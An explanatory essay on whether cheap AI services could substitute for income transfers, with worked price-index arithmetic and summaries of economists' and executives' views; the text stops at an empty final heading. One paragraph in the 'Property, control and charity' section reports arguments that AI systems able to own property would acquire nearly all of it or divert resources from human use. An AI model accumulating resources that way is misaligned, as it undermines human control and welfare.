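# Could cheap AI services replace income redistribution?

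## How a fall in prices changes what people can afford

A government redistributes income when it raises money from some people, mostly through taxes, and uses it to support others. This support, called a transfer, can be cash, such as a pension, or a free or subsidised service, such as a place in a state school. Artificial intelligence (AI) may come to do much of the work that people now do for a living, which has revived an old argument about how large transfers need to be.

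Some technologists and economists argue that income transfers may not need to be large. If AI makes tutoring, legal advice or medical consultations very cheap, people will be able to afford more with the money they already have. Some critics reply that people without wages will need transfers however cheap things become. Others expect AI to make the economy so much bigger that a modest tax will cover whatever transfers are necessary. These are all claims about what people can afford, so they all depend on the same short calculation.

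### Real income, and two ways to raise it

Nominal income is income counted in money. Real income is what that money can buy:

real income = nominal income ÷ price index

A price index tracks the cost of a collection of goods and services, weighting each item by its budget share, the fraction of spending that goes on it. According to the Census Bureau (2025), the median American household had a nominal income of $80,610 in 2023. Prices rose 2.6% over the following year, so that income was worth $82,690 in 2024 dollars. The gap between nominal and real income grows much larger over longer periods. According to Our World in Data's *How are incomes adjusted for inflation?*, British nominal wages have risen 1,695-fold since 1750 and prices 152-fold, so real wages are about 11 times higher.

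In the British case, people grew richer because pay rose faster than prices. The argument for cheap AI services is that real income can also rise when pay stays flat or falls slightly, if prices fall far enough. A transfer instead raises real income by adding to nominal income.

A price cut benefits people in proportion to what they buy, while the benefit of a transfer depends on how much the state gives them. Suppose three households spend $100,000, $20,000 and nothing a year, the last because it has no income or savings. The first two each put 10% of their spending into services that AI can make cheaper. If the price of those services falls by 90%, the richest household saves $9,000 on its old purchases, the middle one saves $1,800 and the poorest saves nothing. If a government handed out the same total of $10,800 in equal shares, each household would get $3,600. However, a transfer has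 to be funded by taxes and a price cut that comes from cheaper production does not, which accounts for much of the price cut's political appeal.

A household with no income can't buy anything at any price above zero, however far prices fall. If AI services became entirely free, that household could use them, but it would still have no way to pay for food or rent. The economist Anton Korinek makes a related point in a talk summarised in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, saying that "post-scarcity" is a misnomer because even cheap resources have prices.

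### A 90% price fall, worked through

Suppose a household has $1,000 a week and spends all of it, $100 on services that AI can make cheaper and $900 on everything else. The price of those services then falls by 90%, and nothing else changes.

If the household keeps buying exactly what it bought before, its weekly bill drops from $1,000 to $910. Its $1,000 can now buy about 10% more than before (1,000 ÷ 910 = 1.099). A 9% pay cut, to $910, would leave it just able to afford its original purchases.

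Most households, though, would buy more of what had become cheap. The elasticity of substitution measures how readily they swap one thing for another. At an elasticity of 0, the household keeps a fixed basket, as above. At an elasticity of 1, the Cobb-Douglas case, it keeps spending $100 on the services, so it gets ten times as much of them while its other purchases stay the same. It would have needed about $1,259 a week at the old prices to be equally well off, a gain of 26%.

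One formula covers the whole range. Write s for the budget share of the services, p for their new price as a fraction of the old one, and σ for the elasticity. The household's price index, starting from 1, becomes

[1 − s + s × p^(1−σ)]^(1/(1−σ))

with p^s as the special case when σ is 1. Setting s at 0.1 gives these results:

| Elasticity of substitution | Gain from a 90% price fall | Pay cut that cancels this gain | Gain if the services become free |
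|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed basket) | 10% | 9% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 13% | 23% |
| 0.6 | 17% | 14% | 30% |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 26% | 21% | no upper limit |

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Improving initial estimates of the Chained Consumer Price Index* (2018) offers evidence on which row is closest to real households. The Bureau calculates the headline consumer price index as if households did not substitute between categories of goods at all within a two-year period. For early estimates of a second index, the "chained" one, it used to take the elasticity as 1. In 2015 it switched to 0.6, which it had estimated from actual spending, and the early estimates then came closer to the final ones.

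A reasonable first guess is therefore about 0.6, which puts the gain at about 17%. For AI services this is only a guess, because 0.6 is an average over more than 200 categories, and the bureau notes that people may swap petrol for bus fares much more or less readily than coffee for tea. The economist whose method the bureau adopted also recommended leaving out items whose prices had dropped steeply, as they would here. Computing power seems to have behaved more like the bottom row. According to an account quoted in Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026), chips became much cheaper for decades, but buyers took so many more of them that the industry kept a modest share of the economy instead of vanishing. It is unclear whether demand for divorce consultations would grow tenfold.

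### Why the gain runs out

In every row but the last, the gain is limited even if the price falls to zero. With a fixed basket, the 90% price fall frees $90 a week and leaves only $10 of spending on the services, so making them free would release only $10 more. The household would then have $1,000 for the other things it buys, on which it used to spend $900, and their prices would not have changed. So with a fixed basket, no price fall can make up for a pay cut that is larger, in percentage terms, than the share of the budget that used to go to whatever got cheaper.

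Substitution raises the ceiling on the household's gains but does not remove it at any elasticity below 1. At 0.5, after the 90% fall, the household uses about 3.4 times as much of the services as before but spends only $34 a week on them. The rest of its money goes on housing, food, transport and other things AI has not made cheaper. As the price falls, the services take up a smaller share of the budget, so each further cut matters less. At an elasticity of 1, the household always spends 10% of its budget on the services, and every further 90% fall is worth another 26%. Making a limited set of services cheaper can therefore bring unlimited gains only if people are willing to keep replacing other things with those services. The other things may also become more expensive in the meantime, a tendency known as Baumol's cost disease.

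Economists who study growth have found the same ceiling for whole economies. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) treat production as a chain of interdependent tasks, so output depends on the weakest links. They then calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some of the tasks. Software accounts for about 2% of American output, and infinite productivity in software would raise total output by about 2% if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. At the same elasticity, infinite productivity in cognitive work worth a third of the economy would raise output by 50%. The second result is very sensitive to the elasticity, dropping to 14% at 0.25 and rising to 238% at 0.75.

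Jones and Tonetti's formula gives smaller gains than the household table. For a 10% share and an elasticity of 0.5, it gives 11% rather than 23%, because it holds the rest of output fixed. A single household that stops paying for services can spend the money on more food or a better flat at the going price. A whole country can do this only if the people and equipment that used to supply the services start producing food and flats instead. When the price collapses for everyone at once, the gain is therefore 23% if displaced workers find equally productive work elsewhere, and 11% if they produce nothing more.

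Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) cites Jones's observation that an ordinary desk now holds roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s. American income per person kept growing at about 2% a year throughout. Growth might have slowed without the added computing power, but the example shows that the price of one input can collapse while average income keeps growing at about the same rate.

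### One cheap service is not a falling price level

A 90% drop in the price of legal advice is a change in a relative price, the price of one thing measured against the prices of others. Deflation is a fall in the general price level. In *Deflation*, a speech he gave as a governor of the US Federal Reserve, Bernanke (2002) said that price declines confined to one sector are not deflation. Cheaper AI services could come with or without deflation. In the worked example, the cost of the fixed basket falls by 9% if other prices stay the same. But a central bank that wants a steady price level can loosen monetary policy until other prices have risen by about 10%. Legal advice is then just as cheap relative to bread, and the household is just as well off, provided its pay has also risen by 10%. The central bank's choice matters a great deal to people with debts, because what they owe is fixed in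 money.

The effect of a fall in the general price level depends on its cause. In supply-driven deflation, production gets cheaper while total spending holds up, so prices fall as output and real incomes rise. In demand-driven deflation, total spending drops, and sellers cut prices because they cannot find buyers. Bernanke thought almost all deflations were of this second, harmful kind. But *The costs of deflations* (2015), a Bank for International Settlements study of up to 38 economies from 1870 to 2013, found only a weak link between falling consumer prices and slow growth. That link came mostly from the Great Depression. After the Second World War, output per person grew slightly faster in years of deflation than in years of inflation, 3.2% against 2.7%, though nearly all of those deflations were brief.

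The Depression shows that falling prices do not necessarily mean prosperity. Between 1929 and 1933, American consumer prices fell by almost a quarter and hourly pay in manufacturing fell by about a fifth. By the identity above, an hour of factory work bought slightly more in 1933 than in 1929. But unemployment rose from 3% to 25% over the same period, and lower prices did little to help people who had lost their wages.

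### Growth already includes the price fall

If "growth" means real growth, economic growth from AI and cheaper services from AI are largely the same benefit, so counting them separately would count much of that benefit twice.

Statisticians calculate real growth by removing the effect of price changes from the change in spending. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the American national accounts, gives the example that spending on oranges may rise because people buy more oranges, because oranges cost more, or both. Only the extra oranges count as real growth. *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell, 2026) calculates real consumption growth across different goods by weighting the growth in the quantity of each good by its share of spending, then adding the results. If a good makes up 20% of spending, 1% more of it adds 0.2% to real consumption.

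The Cobb-Douglas household ends up with ten times the services and the same amount of everything else. With services given a constant weight of 10%, its real consumption grows by 26%, which matches the gain calculated from the price index. These are two measures of the same gain, so adding them together would count the extra services twice.

In arguments over who will gain from AI, it is easy to count the gain from cheaper services twice. Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026) argues, reasonably, that the labour share (the fraction of national income paid for work) is a poor guide to how workers will fare unless we also know how much the economy grows. Suppose the labour share falls from 60% to 40% while real output rises by half, from 100 to 150. Workers as a group receive 60 both before and after. The 150 already includes the gain from cheaper services,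 so that gain can't be added again to put workers ahead.

The national growth figure understates the gain for people who buy more than average of the services that got cheaper, and overstates it for people who buy less. Official statistics also miss some benefits, especially from new products that are free from the day they appear. These are reasons to adjust the growth figure for a particular group of people, but not to add the whole price fall on top.

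### What has to be true for cheap services to replace a transfer

Whether a price collapse can stand in for a transfer comes down to three questions.

Lower costs may not lead to lower prices. For example, AI may make a will cheaper to draft, but the client will pay just as much if the law firm, the software company or an insurer keeps the savings.

How much a household gains from a price fall depends on the share of its budget that it spends on the service. The worked example assumed a share of 10%. At 2%, a household that keeps buying the same things saves only 1.8% of its budget when the price falls by 90%, and people who never paid for the service save nothing.

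The same technology that lowers a price often lowers somebody's pay. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, describe how farm improvements in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries sharply reduced both food prices and farm incomes. Many farmers could not afford to move to the cities to find other work, and they stopped buying factory goods, so in this account urban workers lost out too. If the earner in the table's household is a bookkeeper whose pay halves, a 90% fall in the price of a tenth of the household's budget still leaves it about 45% poorer with a fixed basket, and 37% poorer in the more favourable Cobb-Douglas case.

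## The case that falling prices can do the work of transfers

The best-known version of this case comes from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. In *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman (2021) wrote that a person can afford a good life either by getting more money or through falling prices, which make everyone richer. He expected AI to lower prices because labour is the main cost at many stages of production, and AI would push the price of many kinds of labour "toward zero".

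The title of Sam Altman's essay "Moore's Law for Everything" refers to the pattern in which computer chips became twice as powerful for the same price about every two years. Altman asked readers to imagine the prices of housing, education, food and clothing halving every two years for decades. After ten years, prices would be a thirty-second of their starting level, and $2,000 would buy what $64,000 buys now. Almost any income would then be enough to live on. Redistribution has to keep up with costs, and Altman argued that it could not work alone while housing, health care and higher education kept getting more expensive.

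Altman still called for redistribution. In the same essay, he warned that most people would end up worse off than today if policy did not adapt, and he proposed an "American Equity Fund". Each year the fund would take 2.5% of the market value of large companies, in shares, and 2.5% of the value of privately held land, in dollars, and distribute both to every adult citizen. He estimated the payment at about $13,500 a year after a decade, which is 2.5% of roughly $136 trillion split among 250 million adults. He added that lower prices would let the $13,500 buy much more than it does now.

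Since then Altman has talked more about prices and ownership and less about regular payments. At a seminar transcribed in GovAI's *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022), he summed up his policy as "Make everybody an owner" and said he did not believe in paternalistic institutions deciding what people need. Tangermann's *Sam Altman Says AI Will Cause Massive Deflation* reports that he was asked at an OpenAI event in January 2026 whether AI could close long-standing economic gaps. He replied that it was "going to be massively deflationary" and would make things "radically cheaper", so long as nobody got the policy badly wrong.

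In March, Altman went further and predicted that GDP might plummet in a "forever deflationary world", according to *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance* (Lichtenberg, 2026). That could be true only of nominal GDP, since cheaper production raises real GDP. Altman also said that AI was upsetting the balance of power between labour and capital, and that he didn't think anyone knew what to do about it.

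*Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, June 2026) promised affordable AI for everyone and the opportunity for "a meaningful share in the prosperity AI creates". It did not mention a basic income, a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. This looks like a change of emphasis more than a reversal, because the 2021 fund would already have paid out partly in shares. Scott Santens, who campaigns for a basic income, notes that the investor Vinod Khosla has also floated pooling 10% of every public company for the public. But shares that a government collects and hands out are still a transfer.

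Altman's best evidence for falling prices is the price of AI itself. In *Three Observations* (2025), he estimated that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. He is more cautious about the cost of living. In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (Conversations with Tyler, 2025), he bet that food would be cheaper within a decade and that people would spend less on health care, but he did not expect AI to lower home prices directly soon. Even his 2021 example of robots building a nearly free house assumed "land you already own", which left out the cost of land.

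### If wages crash, must prices crash too?

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made a bolder argument in a post on X on 25 January 2025, which Benzinga reproduced. He wrote that a world in which AI crashes wages is "logically, necessarily" one in which productivity soars and prices fall almost to zero. On this argument, the fall in prices would make up for the fall in wages.

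Andreessen (2026) explained the steps in this argument a year later on Lenny's Podcast. He said AI could replace workers on a huge scale only if the economy were getting far more output from far less input. Whatever AI can produce would then become abundant and its price would collapse, so that something that costs $100 today would cost $10 and later $1. This would be like "giving everybody a giant raise", and people would spend the savings on new things, which would create new industries. Anyone still out of work would cost less to support, because the health care, housing and education that a welfare programme pays for would also be cheaper.

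Andreessen doubts that things will go this far. He thinks mass job losses would require productivity to grow by something like 10% to 50% a year, far faster than ever before in economic history, and he expects shrinking populations to make workers scarcer. But he argues that even the extreme case would turn out well, because "there's no scenario in which everybody's just poor".

The argument works for the things that AI produces. Suppose an accountant charges $200 for a tax return that takes four hours, and AI can do the same return for $2. If competition brings the price down to $2, the accountant can't earn more than 50 cents an hour. Pay and price have both fallen by 99%, so an hour of the accountant's work still buys a quarter of a tax return. But accountants mostly buy other things, and if the price of bread hasn't changed, an hour's work now buys 99% less of it.

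People can also lose their jobs to AI that is only slightly cheaper than they are. If an agent earns $20 for handling calls that AI can handle for $18, a company may replace the agent, and the price of a call will fall by at most 10%. Andreessen could fairly reply that the agent might keep the job by accepting $18, so a crash in wages does require very cheap AI. But minimum wages and fixed pay scales often rule out such a pay cut, and the agent then loses the whole wage.

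Workers can end up poorer even if productivity soars and wages and prices crash across the whole economy, much as Andreessen predicted. Suppose output triples while total spending stays at $100, so that prices fall by two-thirds. Workers used to receive $60 and now receive $10. Their pay has fallen by 83%, more than prices have, so it buys half as much as before. Owners of capital and land used to receive $40 and now receive $90, which buys almost seven times as much.

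They would have broken even at $20, so the result depends on how far the labour share falls. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) cites six well-known economic models of automation, and in all of them the labour share falls toward zero if automation goes far enough. Workers can still gain if output grows fast enough, but soaring productivity does not guarantee that. Andreessen is right that not everybody would be poor, since average real income rises with output per person. But that average includes the owners' income, so it is a poor guide to the income of someone who lives on wages alone.

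### Cheap televisions and million-dollar degrees

Andreessen's 2023 newsletter essay, *Why AI Won't Cause Unemployment*, had made a much gloomier argument about prices. It divided the economy into two parts. In lightly regulated industries, he argued, technology lowers prices and raises quality every year. In education, health care and housing, regulation, licensing and cartels keep new technology out, so prices keep climbing. He foresaw a wall-sized television for $100 and a four-year degree for $1 million. As prices rise in the regulated industries and fall in the others, he argued, the regulated industries take up a growing share of the economy, eventually reaching 99%. He concluded that AI cannot cause mass unemployment because it is "already illegal for most of the economy". Mollman (2023) noted in Fortune that Andreessen had used the same division in a 2017 talk to warn that the slow-changing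 industries would "eat the economy".

Andreessen reposted the 2023 essay on X within about a day of his post on crashing wages. Both arguments can be right. Neither wages nor prices will crash if the law keeps AI out of everything, and both might if the law lets it in everywhere. The difficult case is in between, where AI can do people's paid work but can't lower the price of what they buy. A freelance copywriter could lose most of their income to AI while their rent, health insurance and college fees kept rising, and cheaper software and televisions would make up for little of that.

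Andreessen seems to take this obstacle seriously. On the podcast he described doctors, nurses and hospitals as cartels that would try to block AI medicine, and he hoped only that AI would "maybe" cause people to rethink such rules. In June 2026 he still warned that many of the biggest barriers were institutional, according to the summary of Andreessen and Girishankar (2026), *Beyond P(doom)*. His case for falling prices therefore depends on a political change that he does not confidently predict.

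### Sharing the gains without a tax

Much of the appeal of cheaper services is that they seem to bypass politics. A company can cut its prices without a new tax, a government agency or a majority in Congress. Transfers need all three and may need more. For his fund, Altman also suggested a corps of federal assessors to value land, a constitutional amendment to stop people from voting themselves ever larger payments, and a ban on borrowing against future payments. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a similar proposal, the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, on 18 June 2026, according to the LPE Project, but it cannot help anyone until Congress passes it. Companies, by contrast, have their own reasons to reach poorer customers. Fortune (2023) reported Andreessen's view that AI firms would seek the largest possible market, as Tesla planned to do by making cheaper cars.

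The economist Tyler Cowen worries about how large transfers would affect a country's politics. In *Neglected Open Questions in the Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he pointed to Brunei and Qatar, where citizens receive a lot of money from the government and foreigners do much of the work, an arrangement he found analytically close to living off robots. Both countries are stable monarchies, and Cowen wondered whether a Western democracy could survive if most of its GDP passed through the state. Two small oil states are weak evidence that transfers endanger democracy, since neither was a democracy before the oil money arrived, but people who want AI's gains to reach the public without passing through a government have the same concern.

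Cowen also thought that economists had paid too little attention to AI's effects on consumers. Even someone who loses a job or takes a pay cut because of a robot will get "some recompense on the consumer side". Software is expensive to write but almost free to copy, so its price can fall a long way. His example is mobile phones, which are cheap in Africa and have made it much easier to run a business there. They eliminated few African jobs, because Africa is not a major part of the supply chain. Voters in rich countries rarely support large transfers to distant countries, so for much of the world, AI's main benefit may be cheaper products. The objection about lost wages has less force there, at least where AI does not also displace local workers.

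David Beckworth, a macroeconomist, wants to apply the idea to the whole price level. Elsie Jang, in *A free market solution to AI benefit sharing*, reports his view that taxing AI-driven growth and paying out the proceeds adds a layer to the economy, whereas letting prices fall would spread the gains to everyone automatically. Central banks would have to allow this, since many now aim for prices to rise by about 2% a year. In Beckworth's example, AI raises output by 6% a year while total money income grows by 4%, so prices fall by about 2%. After ten years, people whose money income stayed the same would be about 22% better off, without having to apply for anything. But average real income would have risen by 79% if the population stayed the same, so they would have received a fairly small share of the gains.

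Jang likes the proposal but has several reservations, one of which is that prices fall with costs only if companies compete. Jang cites an estimate that a single training run for a leading AI model could cost $19 billion by 2028, which few companies could afford, and imagines an AI company running its own law firm or hospital chain and keeping the savings as profit. Jang also reports that the median top model on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, stays competitive for only three weeks, and takes this as a sign that the industry will consolidate. This rapid turnover could equally be a sign of fierce competition, which would fit the steep price falls Altman describes.

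Jang worries less about prices falling unevenly across industries, arguing that most of what people in rich countries buy would become far cheaper even if food and housing cost slightly more. A household that spends most of its money on food and housing would benefit little. Jang finds it hardest to answer the objection about people whose work disappears altogether: "You cannot buy discounted products with money you do not have." Jang therefore sees falling prices as a foundation for sharing AI's benefits, with other measures added to make sure that everyone keeps some income.

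These reservations also weaken the claim that price cuts need no political majority. If one company dominates AI, governments may have to break it up or regulate it. If Andreessen is right about licensing, legislators would have to overrule doctors, universities and other well-organised groups before medicine and education could become much cheaper. Chatbot subscriptions can be cheap without legislation, but they are a small part of most people's spending.

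### What the case needs

Prices would have to fall across a very wide range of spending to make up for a serious loss of pay. If the bookkeeper's pay halves, a 90% fall in the price of some services lets the household keep buying the same basket only if those services used to take up at least 56% of its budget. With the elasticity of 0.6 used earlier instead of a fixed basket, the required share is 40%. Shares this large probably have to include some of the things that Altman and Andreessen consider hardest to make cheaper, such as housing. For those prices to fall, regulators would have to allow the use of AI, sellers would have to compete, and land and energy, which Cowen expected to become the scarce inputs, would have to stay affordable.

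Lower prices could also come too late. Someone who loses their job this year has to pay rent at this year's prices, even if prices are lower in ten years. Altman himself expects the next few years to be "a painful adjustment", according to Lichtenberg. Khosla Ventures, Vinod Khosla's investment firm, describes an economic dystopia in which widespread job loss and deflation occur together, purchasing power collapses, and wealth becomes concentrated at the top.

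People would still need some money to spend, and nobody who makes this case relies on falling prices alone. Altman proposed a fund. Andreessen assumes a safety net that has become cheaper to run, although he dislikes basic income and has written that it would turn people into "zoo animals", as Landymore noted in *Top AI Investor Says Goal Is to Crash Human Wages*. Cowen suggested that if prices fell far enough, owning some capital or natural resources might be enough, and that governments could give everyone land, a grant at birth or shares in a national fund. These are all transfers, but they could be smaller if prices fell widely and soon enough.

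## The case that people without wages need transfers however cheap things become

Korinek and Stiglitz expect AI to make the economy richer overall but still think workers will need compensation. A new technology lets a country produce more from the same people and equipment, so the winners gain more money than the losers lose. The winners could therefore compensate the losers and still be better off, but nothing in a market makes them do so.

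### The insurance nobody could buy

Korinek and Stiglitz argue that if people could insure themselves against new technology before they knew whether they would be inventors or workers, the insurance would require the winners from an invention to pay the losers, and everyone would gain from technical progress. These payments would look very much like redistribution, although no government had ordered them. On this view, a government that compensates displaced workers is providing insurance that the market does not offer.

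Nobody sells such insurance, for good reasons. A truck driver would have had to sign up before anyone took AI seriously, because the premium rises as soon as the danger becomes obvious. A contract about something nobody has invented yet is also hard to write. The natural sellers are the entrepreneurs who stand to profit, but they know far more about what is coming than their customers do. An inventor who had signed away all the profits would also have little reason to invent anything.

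People are not obliged to pay under a contract they would have signed but never did, so this argument may not persuade someone who thinks the winners are entitled to their gains. It is a better answer to the objection that compensation makes the economy less efficient. Korinek and Stiglitz accept that redistribution has economic costs. If taxes discouraged so much production that workers ended up worse off even after receiving the money, compensation would fail, and workers would have good reason to resist the technology.

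### Innovators, owners and land

Korinek and Stiglitz argue that AI can raise inequality by giving innovators rents, which are earnings beyond what the innovation cost them, and by changing what workers, capital and land can earn.

A company with a patent or a large head start can keep its prices well above its costs. Governments could lower those prices by enforcing competition law or shortening patents, although shorter patents may also slow innovation. But lower prices mostly help people who already have money to spend. Korinek and Stiglitz suspect that low-skilled workers who lose out might gain more if the government taxed these companies' excess profits and spent the money on programmes for them.

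In a simple model of the change in earnings, machines do exactly the same work as people. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of goods a year, of which workers receive 60 and the owners of capital receive 40. It then adds enough of these machines to expand the workforce by a tenth. In the standard Cobb-Douglas version of the model, output rises to about 106. The new machines earn 5.8 for their owners, and the owners of the existing capital now get 42.4, because there is more labour to use it. Human workers get 57.8, so they lose about as much as the owners of the existing capital gain. Because the model measures wages in goods, the workers are poorer even after accounting for cheaper production.

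Wages may recover later. If people can build more of every kind of capital, the capital stock eventually catches up with the larger workforce, and pay returns to its old level. Workers then receive a shrinking share of a growing economy without becoming poorer in absolute terms. But if production needs something in fixed supply, such as land, people and machines compete for it, its owners capture the long-run gains, and real wages fall. Workers can lose even if scarce land is needed only for their housing.

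However, a tax on land does not reduce the amount of land. A government could take much of the owners' windfall and give it to workers without discouraging production, at least if it can separate the value of the land from that of what people have built on it. So the tax that pays for transfers should do little damage in the case where workers need them most.

### When most income comes from owning things

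In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) ask what happens if production no longer needs human work. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to keep growing because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past. A third hammer is not much use to someone with two hands, so as owners accumulated capital, each extra piece earned less and workers became more valuable. But robots that need no workers would stay useful however many there were, so the share of income going to their owners would rise towards 100%, and people's incomes would depend on how much capital they owned.

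According to Trammell and Patel, about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. The poorer half of the population holds 1% of household-owned public shares, while the richest 1% holds 54%. American incomes before redistribution have a Gini index of 0.42, on a scale from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). Trammell and Patel suggest that full automation could raise this to about 0.95. The highest figure recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. If the rich continued to save more and find better investments, the gap would keep widening.

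Poor countries would also lose their main route to higher incomes. They have been catching up by combining modern equipment with plentiful labour, and this stops working once labour no longer matters. Cheaper products would have to make up for that loss.

Trammell and Patel worry mainly about inequality, not destitution. In a note added in January 2026, they say people might still work in their scenario and that wages could even be very high. Their remedy is a steep, progressive tax on capital, which would probably have to be global because investors can move their money easily. If capital earns 100% a year, an investor who puts all new money into a lower-tax country will have twice as much there as in the original country within a year.

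### Does labour's share have to vanish?

The economist Brian Albrecht replied in Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026). He finds it plausible that capital's share of income will rise, but thinks it would reach 100% only under extreme assumptions. Either machines would have to be perfect substitutes for people in every task, or capital would have to keep growing faster than labour without limit.

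Growth can continue without limit only if another machine is always worth building, however many already exist. Suppose AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year and savers want a return of 3%. Every new machine then has to earn 33% a year. The rapid progress that makes AI good at replacing workers also makes last year's hardware obsolete, which makes unlimited growth harder to achieve. Albrecht thinks capital's share of income could instead settle at 70% or 80%.

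That would still leave workers with only 20% or 30% of national income. If they started with 60%, the economy would have to double or triple just to keep their total income the same, and people who had lost their jobs might get none of it. Albrecht's reply is a good reason to doubt that wages will disappear, but it does not remove the case for transfers.

His objection to the capital tax is more troubling. Suppose savers insist on earning 4% after tax. If the government takes half of the return, an investment has to earn 8% before anyone will make it, so nobody builds the factory that would have earned 6%. Workers then have less equipment to work with, and their pay falls. A global tax would not solve this, because people could still avoid it by saving less. The argument holds as long as new equipment makes workers more productive. It is weaker for machines that only compete with workers,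 like the ones in Korinek and Stiglitz's model.

A tax on spending might avoid the problem, since a constant rate does not penalise saving. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, recommend it as the main source of revenue if wages shrink, because taxes on wages would bring in less just when more people needed help. Cheaper production would make such a tax easier to bear. If AI cuts the price of something from $100 to $80 and the government adds a 25% tax, buyers pay $100 as before, and $20 can go to people without wages. Trammell and Patel agree that a flat tax on spending would be efficient, but say it would not stop ownership from becoming more concentrated.

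### Property, control and charity

In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows easily from their premises, but that they leave several of the most doubtful ones unstated. They assume that humans survive and stay in control, that humans rather than AIs own most of the capital, that courts respect property claims of any size, and that governments can still collect taxes. He argues that if AIs could own property, they would end up with nearly all of it. Korinek and Lockwood consider a milder version, in which AI systems use a growing share of resources for purposes that never contribute to human consumption. Taxes on human spending would then miss much of the economy, and governments would have to tax the AI systems' capital directly.

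Mowshowitz is scathing about the idea that markets alone would look after everyone. If human labour became worthless, he argues, "prices fall and quality rises, and then anyone without enough capital starves anyway". He thinks a very small tax could prevent this. He does not mind extreme inequality in itself, and would be happy with a vastly richer life even if other people owned galaxies.

Governments might not collect the tax. Mowshowitz expects people with no economic or military value to have little leverage, which would leave them relying on charity from governments or private donors. Trammell and Patel are more hopeful. They think that as long as democracy lasts, voters will find it easier to tax inherited capital than earned income, and governments will no longer need to let people keep most of their earnings to encourage hard work. People with no other income would still face a considerable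 risk, because their transfers could end if the political system changed.

### A richer economy with poorer households

Transfers may be necessary long before human work becomes worthless. Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, models an economy in which everyone still has a wage, but households differ in skills and savings. Households can move between high-skilled and low-skilled work. They cannot buy insurance against this change, so they can only protect themselves by saving. Companies choose how much to automate. Automation raises productivity, reduces paid low-skilled work and makes high-skilled workers more valuable. Some of the profits go to households in proportion to the capital they own.

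Bayraktar compares the economy with and without automation under two sets of assumptions. In the pessimistic one, total household consumption falls by about half. In the optimistic one, productivity gains are large and automation makes less of the existing equipment obsolete. These are the results for the optimistic case:

| | Without automation | With automation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total household consumption | 1.246 | 1.474 | +18% |
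| Wages of a low-skilled household | 0.671 | 0.496 | −26% |
| Consumption of low-skilled households with little wealth | 0.844 | 0.702 | −17% |
| Consumption of high-skilled households with little wealth | 1.051 | 1.129 | +7% |

Even in the optimistic case, poor low-skilled households, about a sixth of the population, consume less than they would without automation. Bayraktar concludes that protecting them takes broader ownership, transfers, or some other way of passing on the gains. Broader ownership would require giving capital to people who have none. In Bayraktar's pessimistic case, raising the share of automation profits that goes to existing owners does little for poor households because they own so little. Blocking automation in the optimistic case would protect low-skilled pay but eliminate the entire 18% gain in consumption.

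These results come from assumed scenarios, not forecasts, and they depend on what happens to people's skills. In the pessimistic case, consumption nearly doubles if automation helps people move into high-skilled work instead of pushing them out of it. The model also has only one good, so it cannot represent AI services becoming cheap while food and rent do not.

### Musk's universal high income

Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, wants both transfers and falling prices. In April 2026, in a post reproduced in Reason's *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'*, he called federal cheques the best response to unemployment caused by AI. He said they would not cause inflation, because AI and robots would make output grow far more than the money supply. He repeated the idea in an interview with The Economist in July, but according to Barrington's *Elon Musk Wanted Trillions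 Cut From Washington* (2026), he did not say how large the cheques would be, who would get them or how the government would fund them.

Musk could be right about inflation. Suppose AI doubles output while total spending stays at $100. Prices halve, and everyone with an income can buy twice as much. If the government creates another $100 and gives it to people without jobs, prices stay where they were. The recipients can now buy half of the output, but people with incomes can buy only as much as before, so they fund the cheques by missing out on lower prices. The new money stays in circulation after the recipients spend it, so the government could send the same cheques every year without inflation only if output kept growing or it taxed the money back.

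In *When Billionaires Abolish Economics*, published in The American Spectator, Peter C. Earle argues that creating money only redistributes claims on what the economy produces. This is a fair objection to anyone who thinks the cheques would be free, but people without wages need those claims redistributed. Earle also argues that prices would fall unevenly. AI might make digital services much cheaper without adding land in Manhattan or quickly relieving energy shortages, so the cheques could push up the prices of scarce things even while the overall price level held steady. He also warns that monetary expansion can make borrowing too cheap and encourage bad investments, but this seems to apply more to money that banks lend than to money that the government mails to households.

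Reason accepts that AI will lower prices but denies that it will cause mass unemployment. Machines have been replacing human labour for about 300 years while the number of jobs has kept growing, and people often prefer to deal with other people. Translation became cheaper as AI improved, and customers bought more of it. Some translators specialised in legal or medical work, some used AI to work faster, and others left the industry. Reason mainly warns that generous cheques would discourage people from finding new work just as their old jobs disappeared.

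Discouraging work is a serious drawback when suitable jobs exist, but without them the cheques have little work to discourage. Reason admits that people will need time to find new jobs, but does not explain how they should pay their bills in the meantime. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest subsidising jobs instead of handing out cash if people value work for its own sake, which would also weaken Reason's objection.

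Musk faced a similar question at the White House on 29 September. Stanciuc (2026), in *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare*, reports that he promised everyone in the world better medical care than he gets. "Not if they haven't got a job," a reporter called out. Musk replied that jobs had always changed. He would have answered better by pointing to the cheques he proposes, the part of his plan that would let an unemployed person pay for treatment.

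### Services before cash

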